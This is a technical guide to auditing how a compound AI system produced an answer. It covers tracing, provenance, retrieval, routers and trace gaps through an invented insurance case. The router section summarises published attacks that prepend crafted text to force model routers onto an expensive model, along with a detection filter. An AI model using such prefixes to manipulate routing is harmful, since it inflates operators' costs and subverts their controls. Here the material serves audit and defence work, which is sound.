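# Auditing how a compound AI system produced an answer

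## What a compound AI system is and what an audit of one answer asks

A compound AI system produces an answer using several parts, such as routers, retrieval, tools and more than one model. A common example is a chatbot that searches a company's documents before it replies. Auditing one of its answers means using the records the parts left to work out how they produced it, and testing which part was decisive. This is harder than examining a single model, because a model the user didn't choose may have written the text, using documents the user never saw.

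The survey *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) traces the recent term "compound AI system" to a post from the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research group about a shift from standalone large language models (LLMs, the models that generate text) to systems built around them. A model that a developer has only fine-tuned, or trained further, does not count, because the developer has added nothing outside the model. Usage is loose, though. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) also applies the term to multi-agent systems and language model pipelines.

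*Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) gives the most useful definition for an auditor. In that definition, the system is built from models, ordinary deterministic code, and tools such as databases and search indices. Control logic determines which component handles an input, what context it receives and how the results are combined. An orchestration decision is any such choice about how a run proceeds, including which model to call, what to search for, which passages to keep and which tool to use.

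### The path of one request

A documentation assistant at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is a real example to trace. *chATLAS* (Egan, Elliot and colleagues, 2026) describes the assistant, which searches more than 30,000 documents for the ATLAS experiment, a collaboration of about 6,000 people. The assistant lacks some parts that a compound AI system can have, so examples of those parts come from other deployments.

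Many systems screen requests with a safety classifier, a model that labels text as acceptable or not. The orchestration decision is whether to let the request through, refuse it or pass it to a different model. Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback* describes the last option, in which a classifier declines a request and another Claude model answers it. A fallback is a switch to another model after the first declines, fails or is unavailable. The serving model is the one that generated the text, which may differ from the model requested.

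Anthropic adds in a help page that the checks cover everything the model reads, including web search results and files. A document fetched by the search step can therefore change which model writes the answer. In chATLAS, the safety check runs before any search, so the retrieved documents cannot affect the safety decision.

The same step in chATLAS also routes questions. A single call to a small language model sorts each question into one of a few intents. A physics question goes on to search, while a question about who holds a given post gets a fixed reply pointing to the appointments database, with no model writing an answer. More often, "router" means the component that chooses which model handles a request, for instance a cheap small one or an expensive large one.

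A model and ordinary code can share the routing decision. *Route Before Response* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller for customer service in financial institutions. One model call proposes a destination, and ordinary code checks the proposal against registered identifiers and versioned rules before anything is sent. If the code blocks the proposal, the controller does not use the runner-up instead. chATLAS is designed the opposite way. When its routing call fails, the question still goes to search so that the service stays available. An auditor may therefore find a chATLAS run in which the question went to search without the router having chosen that route.

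Next, another small model rewrites the question, correcting spelling and turning a follow-up into a question that makes sense on its own. The similarity search then runs on the rewritten text, so this step determines what the system searches for. The chATLAS team also tried having a model first write a plausible answer and searching with that. This found more of the right documents but often introduced invented context, and the team did not deploy it.

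Retrieval returns passages, which are pieces of documents that the system may place in the model's input. chATLAS runs one search by similarity of meaning and another by keyword, then merges the two rankings. A passage's score is the sum of 1/(60 + rank) over the lists in which it appears. A passage ranked tenth in both lists scores 2/70, or about 0.029, so it ranks above a passage that is first in one list and missing from the other, which scores 1/61, or about 0.016. The search compares pieces of 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but the model that writes the answer receives the longer parent text around each match. The people who build such a system therefore have to decide how to rank passages, how many to keep and how much surrounding text to pass on.

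Outdated text is a constant risk at this point. Egan and colleagues report that much of the experiment's main wiki is out of date, because people seldom retire or revise pages after the people who wrote them move on. They therefore index only pages modified within the last five years, which leaves 4,450 of more than 35,000. The modification date is only a rough guide to whether a page is current, because fixing a typo makes a page with wrong figures count as recent.

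Tool calls bring in data that the documents do not contain, such as the state of a customer's account. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a deployed customer-service system that combines FAQ articles, customer data and fixed business rules. Its language model chooses whether to answer, ask for clarification or hand off the case, while workflow code controls the external calls and applies the rules. In other systems, the model picks the tool and writes its inputs. An auditor needs to know whether the model or the workflow code controls the calls before asking why a tool ran.

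In the last step, a model writes the answer from the question and the passages. chATLAS uses a separate model for this step from those that route and rewrite. Some systems add another model to grade or edit the draft. The chATLAS team tested a judge model that sent weak answers back for another attempt, and in benchmark studies it corrected over 15% of the answers that were wrong at first. The team left it out of the live service because it added delay and complexity. In systems that include such a step, the draft may be accepted, changed or started again. If it is changed, a single sentence may contain words from two models.

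### An invented case: the burst-pipe limit

In a hypothetical case, a customer asks an insurance company's assistant how much their policy pays for damage from a burst pipe. The assistant replies that it pays up to $10,000, but the current limit is $5,000.

The router scored the request at 0.41 against a threshold of 0.50 and sent it to the small model. Retrieval ranked a passage from an outdated policy, with the old $10,000 limit, first and the current passage seventh. The system kept only the top five, so the current passage was dropped before drafting began. A tool looked up the customer's plan and correctly returned "Standard". The small model drafted the answer, and a second model edited it.

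### Three separate questions

The outdated passage looks like the obvious explanation because it came first and the answer repeats its figure. There are three separate things to establish: that the small model received the passage, that the passage justifies the answer, and that the assistant would have answered differently without it.

"What happened?" is a question about execution, and an auditor can answer it from good records. "What justifies the answer?" is a question about evidential support. A source supports a claim if it justifies the claim, whether or not the model used the source. "What made the answer come out as it did?" is a question about causal influence. A step influenced an outcome if changing the step would have changed the outcome or made it less likely.

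*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases its survey of 71 works on this separation. It covers AI agents, meaning models that plan steps and call tools, but its distinctions apply to any compound system. To test for support, a third party reads the source and the claim and judges whether the source, taken as given, justifies the claim to a standard fixed in advance. This test ignores the run, so it does not matter whether the agent cited the source or even read it. The test for influence is to remove or change something and run the system again.

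The two tests can disagree. Wang and colleagues work through a case in which a tool output changes a decision without justifying the resulting claim. The plan lookup in the insurance case could be an example. Suppose that, without the word "Standard", the assistant would have asked the customer which plan they had and quoted no limit. Then the lookup influenced the answer but doesn't support any figure, because "Standard" contains no limit. Conversely, if the small model had learned the $10,000 figure in training and would have written it without any passages, the outdated passage supports the figure but didn't influence it.

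Support also depends on dates. The outdated passage, read alone, justifies $10,000, but an assessor who has both passages and knows which policy is in force would reject the figure. Wang and colleagues similarly say that an assessor needs to know the authority and timing of a piece of evidence, as well as its text, to judge that it has overturned an earlier claim.

A list of claims and their sources cannot replace a record of the run, either. Wang and colleagues represent a run as a graph whose points are items (passages, tool outputs, claims) and steps (searches, tool calls), with typed links between them. Their evidence view keeps the links that show support, contradiction and derivation of content, but drops the links that show what each step used, produced or triggered. Many different graphs therefore have the same evidence view. If the large model had handled the burst-pipe request,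 received the same outdated passage and written the same $10,000, the supporting evidence would be identical, and an auditor who had only that evidence could not tell which model produced the answer.

Wang and colleagues conclude from these definitions that an organisation that wants auditable agents should keep its logs at the level of steps and spend its budget on the ability to rerun a run and on a protocol for human judgements of support. They argue for this without testing it, but the argument is hard to fault, because no log, however detailed, records what would have happened otherwise. They allow an exception when ordinary code starts a step in response to an event, since the rule itself fixes the cause and a log can record it. The insurance router appears to fit this exception if its threshold is a rule in code, because the request then went to the small model because 0.41 is below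 0.50. The rule does not establish whether choosing the small model made the answer wrong.

### Traces, spans and provenance

Software engineers already had a way to record what happened. *Traces*, documentation from the open-source software-monitoring project OpenTelemetry, defines a trace as the path of a request through an application. A trace consists of spans, each of which records the start, end, inputs and outputs of one operation. All the spans of one run share a trace identifier, and every span except the topmost also carries its parent's identifier. An auditor can use these identifiers to rebuild the run as a tree, with the customer's request at the top and the routing, search, lookup, drafting and editing beneath it.

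Provenance records what each item in a run was derived from and by which operation. *PROV-Overview* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, describes provenance as information about the things, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data, which readers can use to judge its quality or reliability. In the insurance run, the tree of spans would show that editing came after drafting, and provenance would add that the final answer is an edited version of that particular draft.

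Wang and colleagues point to two ways a plain log misleads here. It often puts a tool call and its result in a single entry, although the call is an event and the result is an item whose content a reader can compare with a claim. It also lists entries in time order, which is easy to mistake for dependence. The plan lookup ran before the draft existed, but that alone does not show that the draft depended on it.

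### Who asks

An engineer at the insurance company wants to know what to repair, so causal influence matters most to them. If the editing model introduced the figure, cleaning up the document index would not fix the fault.

The company itself may also have to settle who answers for the error, since the search index, the router and the models can come from different suppliers. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, describe how this goes wrong: each component passes its own review, the combination does harm, and each party points to another. They define a party's causal contribution as a difference between two probabilities:

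contribution = Pr(harm, given the run) − Pr(harm, given the run without that party's decisions)

If, for example, the wrong limit appears in 90% of runs like the recorded one and in 20% of runs where a neutral ranking replaces the search supplier's, that supplier's contribution is 0.7. Contributions need not add up to one. When an error requires two failures together, removing either one prevents it, so both parties score high. Hu and colleagues treat the quantity as an ideal that reruns and controlled removals can approximate. They distinguish it from responsibility, which they say also depends on what the party could reasonably have foreseen.

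Regulators have begun to ask about insurers' use of AI in a structured way. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reports that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together US state insurance regulators, gave an update on its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement in August 2026. The supplement is a common set of questions for examining how insurers use and oversee AI. It creates no new law and certifies nothing. It covers an insurer's use of AI as a whole, so the burst-pipe answer would probably come up as one piece of evidence about the insurer's controls.

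The customer with the flooded kitchen has simpler questions about how much the policy pays and whether the company had grounds for the figure it gave. These are mostly questions of evidential support, and the router's score does not help answer them.

Outside evaluators need to know which system they have measured. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, maintains a testing tool called Inspect. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect records which model produced each output when a Claude model's classifiers decline a request. Without that record, evaluators could credit one model with another's answers.

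Most of these people work from records that somebody else made, which Wang and colleagues note is often the case with traces. A customer or a regulator therefore has reason to ask whether the insurer's record is true and complete before drawing conclusions from it.

### The suspects

| Suspect | What the run shows | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | The outdated passage came 1st, the current one 7th | Whether the $10,000 in the answer came from that passage |
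| Cutoff | The system kept 5 passages | Whether the small model would have preferred the current passage if it had received both |
| Router | A score of 0.41 sent the request to the small model | Whether the large model would have noticed that the passage was out of date |
| Plan lookup | The tool correctly returned "Standard" | Whether that word steered the answer |
| Small model | It wrote the draft | Which limit the draft gave, and where the model got it |
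| Editing model | It changed the draft | Whether it touched the figure, or removed a warning about it |

More than one of these may have mattered. The ranking excluded the current passage only because the cutoff was 5. With a cutoff of 7, the small model would have received both limits. Reading the draft would be the fastest way to narrow the possibilities. If it already contained $10,000, the editing model did not introduce the figure. If nobody saved the draft, it is very hard to tell which of the two models did.

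## Building a trace that covers the whole run

The insurance company can read the small model's draft today only if its software saved the draft at the time. When engineers set up tracing, usually long before anyone complains about an answer, they decide whether the software saves drafts, which operations get a span, and whether spans from different services end up in the same trace.

### How identifiers join the spans

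Tracing begins when the customer's question reaches the company's first service. The tracing software there generates a random trace identifier and opens the root span with its own identifier. When the service starts another operation, such as scoring the request for the router, the software opens a new span under the same trace identifier and records the span that was already open as its parent.

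The search index may run on another machine or at another company, so the request has to carry these identifiers. The W3C's Trace Context standard defines the `traceparent` header for this. It holds a version number, a 32-character trace identifier, the 16-character identifier of the calling span, and a flag for whether the caller is keeping the trace. The search service reads the header, opens its own span under the same trace identifier and sets the caller's span as the parent. Each service sends its finished spans to storage separately, often out of order, and the storage system uses the identifiers to assemble the tree.

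If the header goes missing, the search service still records its work, but it has no trace identifier to copy. It generates a new one, and the search becomes the root of a second trace. The company then has two separate traces, one containing the question and answer and the other containing only the search. A gateway that strips unfamiliar headers would cause this. Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, warns in the talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* that one non-compliant layer breaks the whole chain.

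A lost span leaves different evidence from a lost header. If the header arrived but the calling span never reached storage, the search span has the right trace identifier and a parent identifier that matches no stored span. An auditor then knows that a span is missing and what its identifier is. If the header was lost, the auditor first has to notice that a second trace exists. They can try to match the two traces by time or by the wording of the query, but that is guesswork if many customers asked about burst pipes on the same cold night.

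### The span tree of the burst-pipe answer

This is a possible tree for the insurance run, with short numbers in place of real identifiers. All seven spans carry the same trace identifier.

```
01  invoke_workflow policy_assistant   (no parent)
├── 02  route request                  parent 01   score 0.41, threshold 0.50
├── 03  retrieval policy_index         parent 01   outdated 1st, current 7th
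├── 04  select passages                parent 01   kept the top 5
├── 05  execute_tool plan_lookup       parent 01   returned "Standard"
├── 06  chat small-model               parent 01   wrote the draft
└── 07  chat editing-model             parent 01   wrote the final answer
```

Span 04 is easy to leave out, because cutting a ranked list to five passages takes one line of code. If the search service makes the cut and returns only those five, the trace won't contain the current policy. An auditor might well conclude that the index lacked the policy, and the company would then spend time adding a document that was already there. Recording the ranked list before the cut avoids this mistake.

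### What the OpenTelemetry conventions cover

Another company could build the same tree with different field names. OpenTelemetry publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names and meanings for the fields in a span, so that tools and auditors can read traces from different sources. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, OpenTelemetry's work on generative AI began in April 2024, when it formed a special interest group. The group first covered calls to language models, and later agents, tool calls, message content and evaluation.

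OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls, retrieval and tools. A companion document, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, covers agents and workflows. Both distinguish fields that software normally fills in from those it fills in only when an operator asks.

| Span | Normal contents | Contents only if the operator switches them on |
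|---|---|---|
| Model call | Requested model, responding model, sampling settings, token counts, reason the model stopped | Instructions, input messages, output messages, tool definitions |
| Retrieval | Data source | Query text, identifier and score of each document |
| Tool | Tool name and type, call identifier | Arguments, result |
| Agent | Agent name, identifier and version, requested model | Instructions, input messages, output messages |
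| Workflow | Workflow name | Input messages, output messages |

With default settings, a fully compliant trace of the insurance run would show that the assistant searched the policy index, that a tool called `plan_lookup` ran, and that two models produced text, with token counts for each. It would not include the passages, the word "Standard", the draft or the $10,000 figure.

The default exists because prompts and answers are often large and often contain personal data. OpenTelemetry offers two alternatives. Operators can put the text directly on the spans, which it considers best suited to settings such as testing, where volumes are manageable and privacy rules either don't apply or are met. For live systems with sensitive data, it recommends storing the text elsewhere under separate access controls and putting a reference on the span. An insurer that must answer for the figures it quotes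 probably needs the second arrangement. The document does not yet define a common form for those references, so an auditor will need the operator's help to find the text for a span.

According to Holloran's *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (2026), the `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_CONTENT` setting controls content capture and defaults to `NO_CONTENT`. An auditor should find out what its value was when the system produced the answer, since somebody may have changed it after a complaint.

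The separate fields for the requested and responding models matter when the system falls back to another model. The conventions require software to record the requested model if its name is available, but only recommend recording the responding model. The provider field is even less reliable. Several companies offer other companies' models through an interface that looks like OpenAI's, and the tracing software fills in the provider based on the information it has, which may be wrong.

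OpenTelemetry's conventions for models, retrieval and tools had no fields for a router's candidates, their scores or the reason for its choice in the version published before the conventions moved elsewhere. The insurance company would have to add its own fields to record the values 0.41 and 0.50.

Two other rules affect how an auditor reads a tree. First, one span should cover a whole model call, including automatic retries. Holloran explains that if the retry loop sits outside the span, a rejected request followed by a success looks like one fast call. A single span gives the true total time but doesn't necessarily show how many attempts there were, so an auditor who cares about failed attempts needs a child span for each attempt. Second, software should emit a workflow span only if it can reliably tell a workflow from a single agent. OpenTelemetry says the agent framework CrewAI can do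 this, while another, ADK, reports its workflows as agents. A workflow span may therefore be missing only because of the framework used.

The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository. Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. On 4 December, Holloran still gave the status of everything in it as "Development", so field names can change. The field for the provider's name, for example, has changed from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, and a search for the newer name finds nothing in a trace from older software. Groves found in May 2026 that OpenTelemetry's own Python package still used an older scheme by default. An auditor should check which version of the conventions the software followed before treating any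 field as empty.

### Questions for a provenance graph

In the insurance tree, six spans hang from the same root. The tree gives their order, but it doesn't show which results went into the draft. PROV-DM, the W3C's data model for provenance, is built for this. It describes entities (such as a passage or a draft), activities (such as drafting) and agents (the people, organisations or software responsible), and it connects them with typed links. The graph for the insurance run would include these:

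- drafting → *used* → the outdated passage
- drafting → *used* → the result "Standard"
- the draft → *was generated by* → drafting
- the final answer → *was derived from* → the draft

Suppose the company wants to know which other customers received answers drafted with the same outdated passage. If the passage has one identifier across all runs, an auditor can start from it and follow the links forward to every draft and answer that used it. The span trees have no such links, so the auditor would have to open each trace and search its text, which works only if the company saved the text.

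The tree is better at showing steps that produced nothing. If the first search timed out and a second one succeeded, the tree contains both, with an error on the first. An auditor who follows the provenance graph back from the answer never reaches the failed search, because nothing in the answer came from it. PROV-DM can record that search, but the auditor has to look for it separately.

PROV-DM also treats use and derivation as different relations. A drafting step may use five passages and produce a draft that derives from only one of them, or from none. Software can record use automatically because it assembles the model's input, but it can't observe which passages the model drew on. A derivation link between a passage and the draft is therefore a hypothesis that still needs testing. PROV-AGENT, which extends the W3C PROV model to AI agents, adds prompts, responses and model calls to the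 graph. This lets an auditor follow one model's output into later steps, but it doesn't show which passages the model drew on.

Many systems keep only a log in time order. AgentTrails rebuilds the dependencies between steps from such logs. Any reconstruction has to infer links that nobody recorded, so it can add false links and miss real ones. In the insurance run, the figure $10,000 appears in the outdated passage and then in the answer, so a method that looks for repeated text would link them even if the small model would have given that figure without the passage. The same method would miss any effect of the word "Standard", which the answer doesn't repeat. If the search and the plan lookup ran at the same time, their order in the log isn't evidence that one depended on the other. Rebuilt links are useful for deciding where to look, but an auditor should keep them separate from links that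 the software recorded during the run.

### What observability platforms do to the record

Companies often store and view traces in an observability platform, such as LangSmith, Langfuse, Phoenix, MLflow or Weave. The platform's copy can differ from what the application sent. For example, according to its documentation, MLflow keeps its own field names and, if the operator enables the option, converts them to the OpenTelemetry names when it exports a trace. The main conversions are for the type of operation, the model, the provider, token counts, inputs and outputs. The model's name goes into the field for the requested model, so an auditor who receives an exported copy should check separately which model responded.

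Groves ranked tools by how well they preserve the conventions and put Langfuse and OpenInference, the set of field names associated with Phoenix, at the bottom. According to the talk, Langfuse's adapter rewrites the standard names under its own prefix, and OpenInference's adapter rewrites them to begin with `llm.`. Groves works for a competitor and jokes about the ranking's objectivity in its title, so the order calls for some caution. Renaming is a fairly mild problem for an audit, because a renamed field can still hold the right value.

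Losing the trace's structure is worse. Groves reports that OpenLIT, another tracing tool, attaches tool calls to the parent span as fields instead of giving each call a child span. In the insurance tree, the plan lookup would then have no start time, end time or identifier of its own. Conversely, if a framework already emits spans and a developer adds a wrapper that also emits them, one model call can appear twice, and an auditor could mistake the copy for a retry.

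Some errors appear only on the dashboard. If a platform is set up to read a field under one name and the application used another, the dashboard shows a zero with no error message. Groves advises reading the raw spans, which for an audit means the spans the application emitted, before any platform converted them. Model providers have also begun to supply spans. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that Anthropic launched OpenTelemetry export in public beta in October 2026, covering its Messages API, managed agents and developer kits.

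### How gaps appear in a trace

**Sampling.** Busy services often keep only some of their traces. Head sampling decides which to keep as each run begins, before anyone can know that the answer will be wrong. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be available by then, such as the operation, provider and requested model, and none of them depends on the answer. If the insurer keeps a random 10% of traces, a complaint has a 90% chance of concerning a run with no trace. Tail sampling decides after the run ends, so it can keep every run that had a software error. It might still discard the burst-pipe run, which quoted the wrong limit but finished without a software error.

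Services that sample independently leave partial traces. If two services each keep a random 10% of runs, only 1% of runs will have spans from both, and 18% will have spans from just one. The flag in the `traceparent` header prevents this if every service follows it. A run's messages may be saved even when its trace isn't, because the conventions let operators add an upload step that saves them whether or not the sampler keeps the span. An auditor who finds no trace should also ask whether the operator stored the messages this way.

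**Truncated content.** Storage systems limit field size, and the conventions allow software to shorten individual messages while keeping the structure around them intact, so a truncated record can look complete. An auditor can check for this by comparing the recorded token count with the length of the saved messages. If the small model's span lists 3,000 input tokens and the saved messages come to about 1,800, some of the input is missing from the record.

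Cached text can make this comparison misleading, a problem Holloran describes in connection with cost reports. OpenAI's input count includes text the provider cached from earlier requests, but Anthropic's leaves it out. Under the convention, software should report the total. Suppose 1,200 of the 3,000 tokens came from the cache and the software copied Anthropic's figure unchanged. The span would then show 1,800 tokens, and the shortened text would appear to match perfectly.

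When a part of the system has no span, the gap usually shows up as a mismatch between neighbouring steps or as unexplained time. For example, the search returned seven passages but the small model received five, and no span between them accounts for the difference. Such gaps are likely in code that a company writes for itself. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans by hand for tools that their own code runs, wherever automatic instrumentation doesn't cover them. Groves says the quality of in-house tracing ranges from perfect to wildly off.

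**Work that runs later.** The assistant may put its draft on a queue for the editing model to collect a minute later. If the queued message carries the trace identifier, the editing span stays in the same trace, though it looks odd because it starts after its parent has ended. Without the identifier, the editing becomes a separate trace, and the main trace seems to end with the draft. Getting this right takes effort even for specialists. OpenTelemetry's *Improving Async Workflow Observability in Dapr* describes how contributors from several communities worked together to improve tracing of asynchronous workflows in Dapr, a toolkit for building distributed applications.

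A correctly written span can still fail to arrive. autotel's *Debug missing spans*, a troubleshooting guide for a tracing package, follows a span from the code through the sampler, exporter and network to storage. Along this path, the tracing software may start too late to record the first operations, the exporter may fail to log in, or a rate limit may silently discard spans. A trace with no fallback span is therefore weak evidence that no fallback occurred, unless the auditor knows that such spans normally arrive.

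### A completeness check

An auditor can look for all of these gaps with one procedure.

1. **List the parts from the code and configuration that ran that day.** The trace can't supply this list, since a part with no span is absent from it. Mark every part that emits no span as a known gap. GitLab publishes a comparable list for the metrics, or running counts, of its agent platform. It names workflow starts, finishes and retries among the signals with no such metric, and adds that internal events exist for some of the missing signals. A gap in one record may have a substitute in another, so the auditor should ask.

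2. **Check the tree.** The run should have one trace identifier and one root, and every parent identifier should match a span in the trace. Then search the surrounding minutes for stray traces that contain the customer's question or the answer.

3. **Compare what each step sent with what the next step received.** Datadog measures the completeness of its own data pipelines in this way, splitting them into segments that include the stretches between services and tracking each payload through them. In the insurance run, the auditor would compare the selected passages with the small model's input, the draft with the editing model's input, and the editing model's output with the message that the customer received.

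4. **Compare token counts with saved text,** after finding out how the software counts cached tokens.

5. **Compare totals across many runs.** Narwal (2026), in slides from Bloomberg, recommends comparing the number of items that one stage received with the number that a later stage processed, allowing for expected differences and delays. Suppose the insurer's web server logged 10,000 questions in a day and the sampler keeps a random 10%. About 1,000 traces should exist, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 30. Chance would very rarely produce fewer than 910, so a count of 640 means that traces are getting lost somewhere else.

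6. **Send test questions with known paths through the system.** Narwal recommends test events of this kind as well. For an audit, some of them should trigger a fallback, a failed tool call and a queued edit, because ordinary questions may never exercise those paths. The test shows how the system behaves now, so it is good evidence about the original run only if nobody has changed the tracing since.

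Software can do part of this work. OpenTelemetry's tool Weaver checks the names and types of fields against the conventions. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which AI agents write the tracing code for a framework and use Weaver to check it, while engineers review the plan and the finished code. Weaver examines what an application emits, so it can catch a misnamed field in the plan lookup's span, but it can't be relied on to notice that the passage selection has no span.

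Comparing neighbouring steps can also recover lost material. If the small model's output is missing from span 06, the same draft should appear in the input of span 07, because the editing model had to receive it. This works only if the company had switched on content capture for at least the span 07 call.

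## Recording why the router chose a model

Span 02 of the insurance trace records a score of 0.41 and a threshold of 0.50. An auditor can use these numbers to explain why the software sent the burst-pipe question to the small model, as long as the auditor knows how the router calculates its scores and what else could have decided the route.

### How routers decide

Most routers have to guess how well each model would answer before any of them has tried. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, describe three common methods:

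- **Similarity.** The router finds past questions that resemble the new one and picks the model that did best on them.
- **Classification.** A trained classifier predicts which model will give the better answer.
- **Scoring.** A scoring model estimates how well each candidate would do, and the router picks the highest.

RouteLLM, an older research design, reduced the choice between two models to a threshold rule:

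use the strong model if Pr(strong model gives the better answer) ≥ t; otherwise use the weak model

In the insurance run, the threshold t is 0.50 and the score is 0.41, so the question goes to the small model. If t had been 0.40, the question would have gone to the large model, along with every other question scoring between 0.40 and 0.50, and the company's bill would have risen.

A score of 0.41 means different things in different routers. One that Zhang and colleagues tested, built on the language model BERT, estimates the probabilities that the strong model wins, that the two models tie and that the weak model wins, but uses only the first as its score. If the insurance router works this way, its full output might be 0.41, 0.45 and 0.14, meaning that the small model will probably do as well as the large one but seldom better. Another router in the tests predicts how good the weak model's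 answer will be on a scale from 1 to 5, and its score is the chance of a rating below 4. In that router, 0.41 would contain no information about the large model.

The routers' scores are also on different scales. Zhang and colleagues set each router's threshold at its median score, so that half the questions went to each model. On 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the median was 0.59 for the BERT router and between 0.20 and 0.25 for the other three. A question scoring 0.41 would go to the weak model under the BERT router's threshold and to the strong model under the others.

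A cascade runs the cheap model first and calls a stronger one only if the answer fails a check. FrugalGPT was an early example. Because the decision depends on the cheap model's answer, the log needs to include that answer and the result of the check. A cascade might well have missed the burst-pipe error, since the cheap model had a passage that stated $10,000 and its answer would have looked well supported.

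Some systems use a cascade for the routing decision itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives example code in which a fast router picks a tool in about 30 milliseconds, and a language model decides instead if the router's confidence is too low. The code returns the tool, the confidence and whether the language model was used. When the language model is used, its choice replaces the fast router's, but the code still returns the fast router's confidence. A log of those three values would then pair the language model's tool with a confidence score that may have been for a different tool. Engineers can prevent this by saving both choices.

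### The router in ChatGPT

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router considered the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on signals such as users switching models by hand. The same question could therefore go to a different model a few weeks later, which is one reason to log the router's version.

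Most ChatGPT users now choose for themselves when to use reasoning. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for Free and Go users in December 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced the same change for Plus and Pro subscribers on 14 September 2026. Those subscribers set the amount of thinking with a slider. An October version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* adds that typing "think harder" no longer changes the level.

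ChatGPT can still switch models automatically for safety reasons or when a user reaches a limit. For example, OpenAI moves users on the $200 Pro plan to GPT-5.6 Thinking when they exhaust their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance. In business accounts, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, ChatGPT can add reasoning while the menu still shows "Instant", and a setting named "Higher intelligence" controls this. An auditor of a ChatGPT Business answer needs to know the value of that setting, because the menu label doesn't show whether ChatGPT added reasoning.

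### What to record

| Field | Possible entry for the burst-pipe run | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate models | small, large | Whether the large model was an option |
| Every score | 0.41 for the large model | How close the decision was |
| Threshold | 0.50 | Whether the software applied the rule correctly |
| Router version | 7 | Whether today's router would give the same score |
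| Policy version | 12 | Which business rules applied that day |
| Exact router input | The full text, including anything the software added | Whether the router saw what the customer wrote |
| Cost and load limits | None reached | Whether the large model was too busy or over budget |
| Overrides | None | Whether a rule or a person replaced the router's choice |

Suppose the company had logged only the chosen model. Any of these explanations would fit:

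- The question scored below the threshold.
- The large model was overloaded, or the company had spent its budget for the day.
- A company rule sends all questions about policy limits to the small model.
- An engineer had removed the large model from the list of candidates.
- The router crashed and the software used its default.

Each one calls for a different repair. Retraining the router would be a waste of time if the budget had run out.

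The score and the threshold don't always determine the route either. If the question scored 0.41 and the budget had also run out, the small model would have answered even with a threshold of 0.40. The log should therefore include the result of every rule that could have decided the route, even when another rule had already decided it. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes an assistant with a helpful design for overrides, in which escalating a conversation produces an explicit routing decision with a reason code. An auditor can count such codes across thousands of runs, which is much harder with free text.

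Policy versions matter because companies change their routing rules. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), ChatGPT's router used to send parts of conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models. In October 2025, OpenAI began sending them to GPT-5 Instant instead, after improving how that model handled them. Identical messages sent before and after the change could have reached different models, even if the router classified them the same way.

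The exact input matters because a small change to it can make the router choose a different model. Zhang and colleagues tested attacks that added specially written text before ordinary questions. The results were more concerning when the attacks aimed to force the router to use the expensive model, and against one of the four routers they succeeded every time on nearly all the benchmarks. The added text often resembled a complex question, which pushed simple questions over the threshold.

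These were deliberate attacks, so they don't show how often ordinary rewording changes a route. But an insurer's own software may add a greeting, the customer's plan or earlier messages before the router reads the question. If a question scores 0.49, even a small increase in its score can change the route. An auditor who tests the router with only the customer's words could get a different score and wrongly conclude that the log is false.

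Zhang and colleagues also built a filter that detects such attacks before they reach the router. On average, it wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of normal questions. At 2.5%, the filter would wrongly flag 250 questions a day for an insurer that receives 10,000 normal ones, so the log should also include the filter's decision.

### Is a score a reason?

The threshold rule explains the route but not why this question scored 0.41. The score may reflect the question's length, its everyday wording or its resemblance to easy questions in the training data. An engineer would need to know which of these affected the score to prevent similar errors.

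*Routesplain* (Štorek, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) describes a router for programming questions that is meant to show why it chose a model. A classifier first labels the question with named concepts, such as the task, the programming language, the software libraries it needs and its complexity. A separate classifier then picks a model using only those labels, so the logged labels contain everything the second classifier used.

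An auditor can also edit a label and rerun the second stage. Štorek and colleagues did this with artificial examples that differed only in programming language. Changing the language raised the combined chance of selecting the three best models for the new language by 37 percentage points. An insurer could build a similar router with a label such as "asks for a coverage limit" and test whether switching it on sends the burst-pipe question to the large model.

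Making the router transparent reduced its accuracy only slightly. The evaluation used 16 models and a collection of 38,685 examples. At one setting, Routesplain was 8.5 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4.1 alone and cost 39% less. At most cost settings, it performed about as well as an opaque neural-network router, which did significantly better at three settings and significantly worse at one. Retraining takes about a minute on one graphics processor.

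Complexity, the most influential label, is also the hardest to interpret. Routesplain defines it as the share of models that fail on a question, so a high value predicts failure but doesn't identify what makes the question hard. Replacing the predicted complexity with the true value raised accuracy from 62.3% to 66.3%, but nobody can know the true value without first running the models. The classifier that assigns the labels is also opaque, so an auditor can see that it labelled a question as easy but not why.

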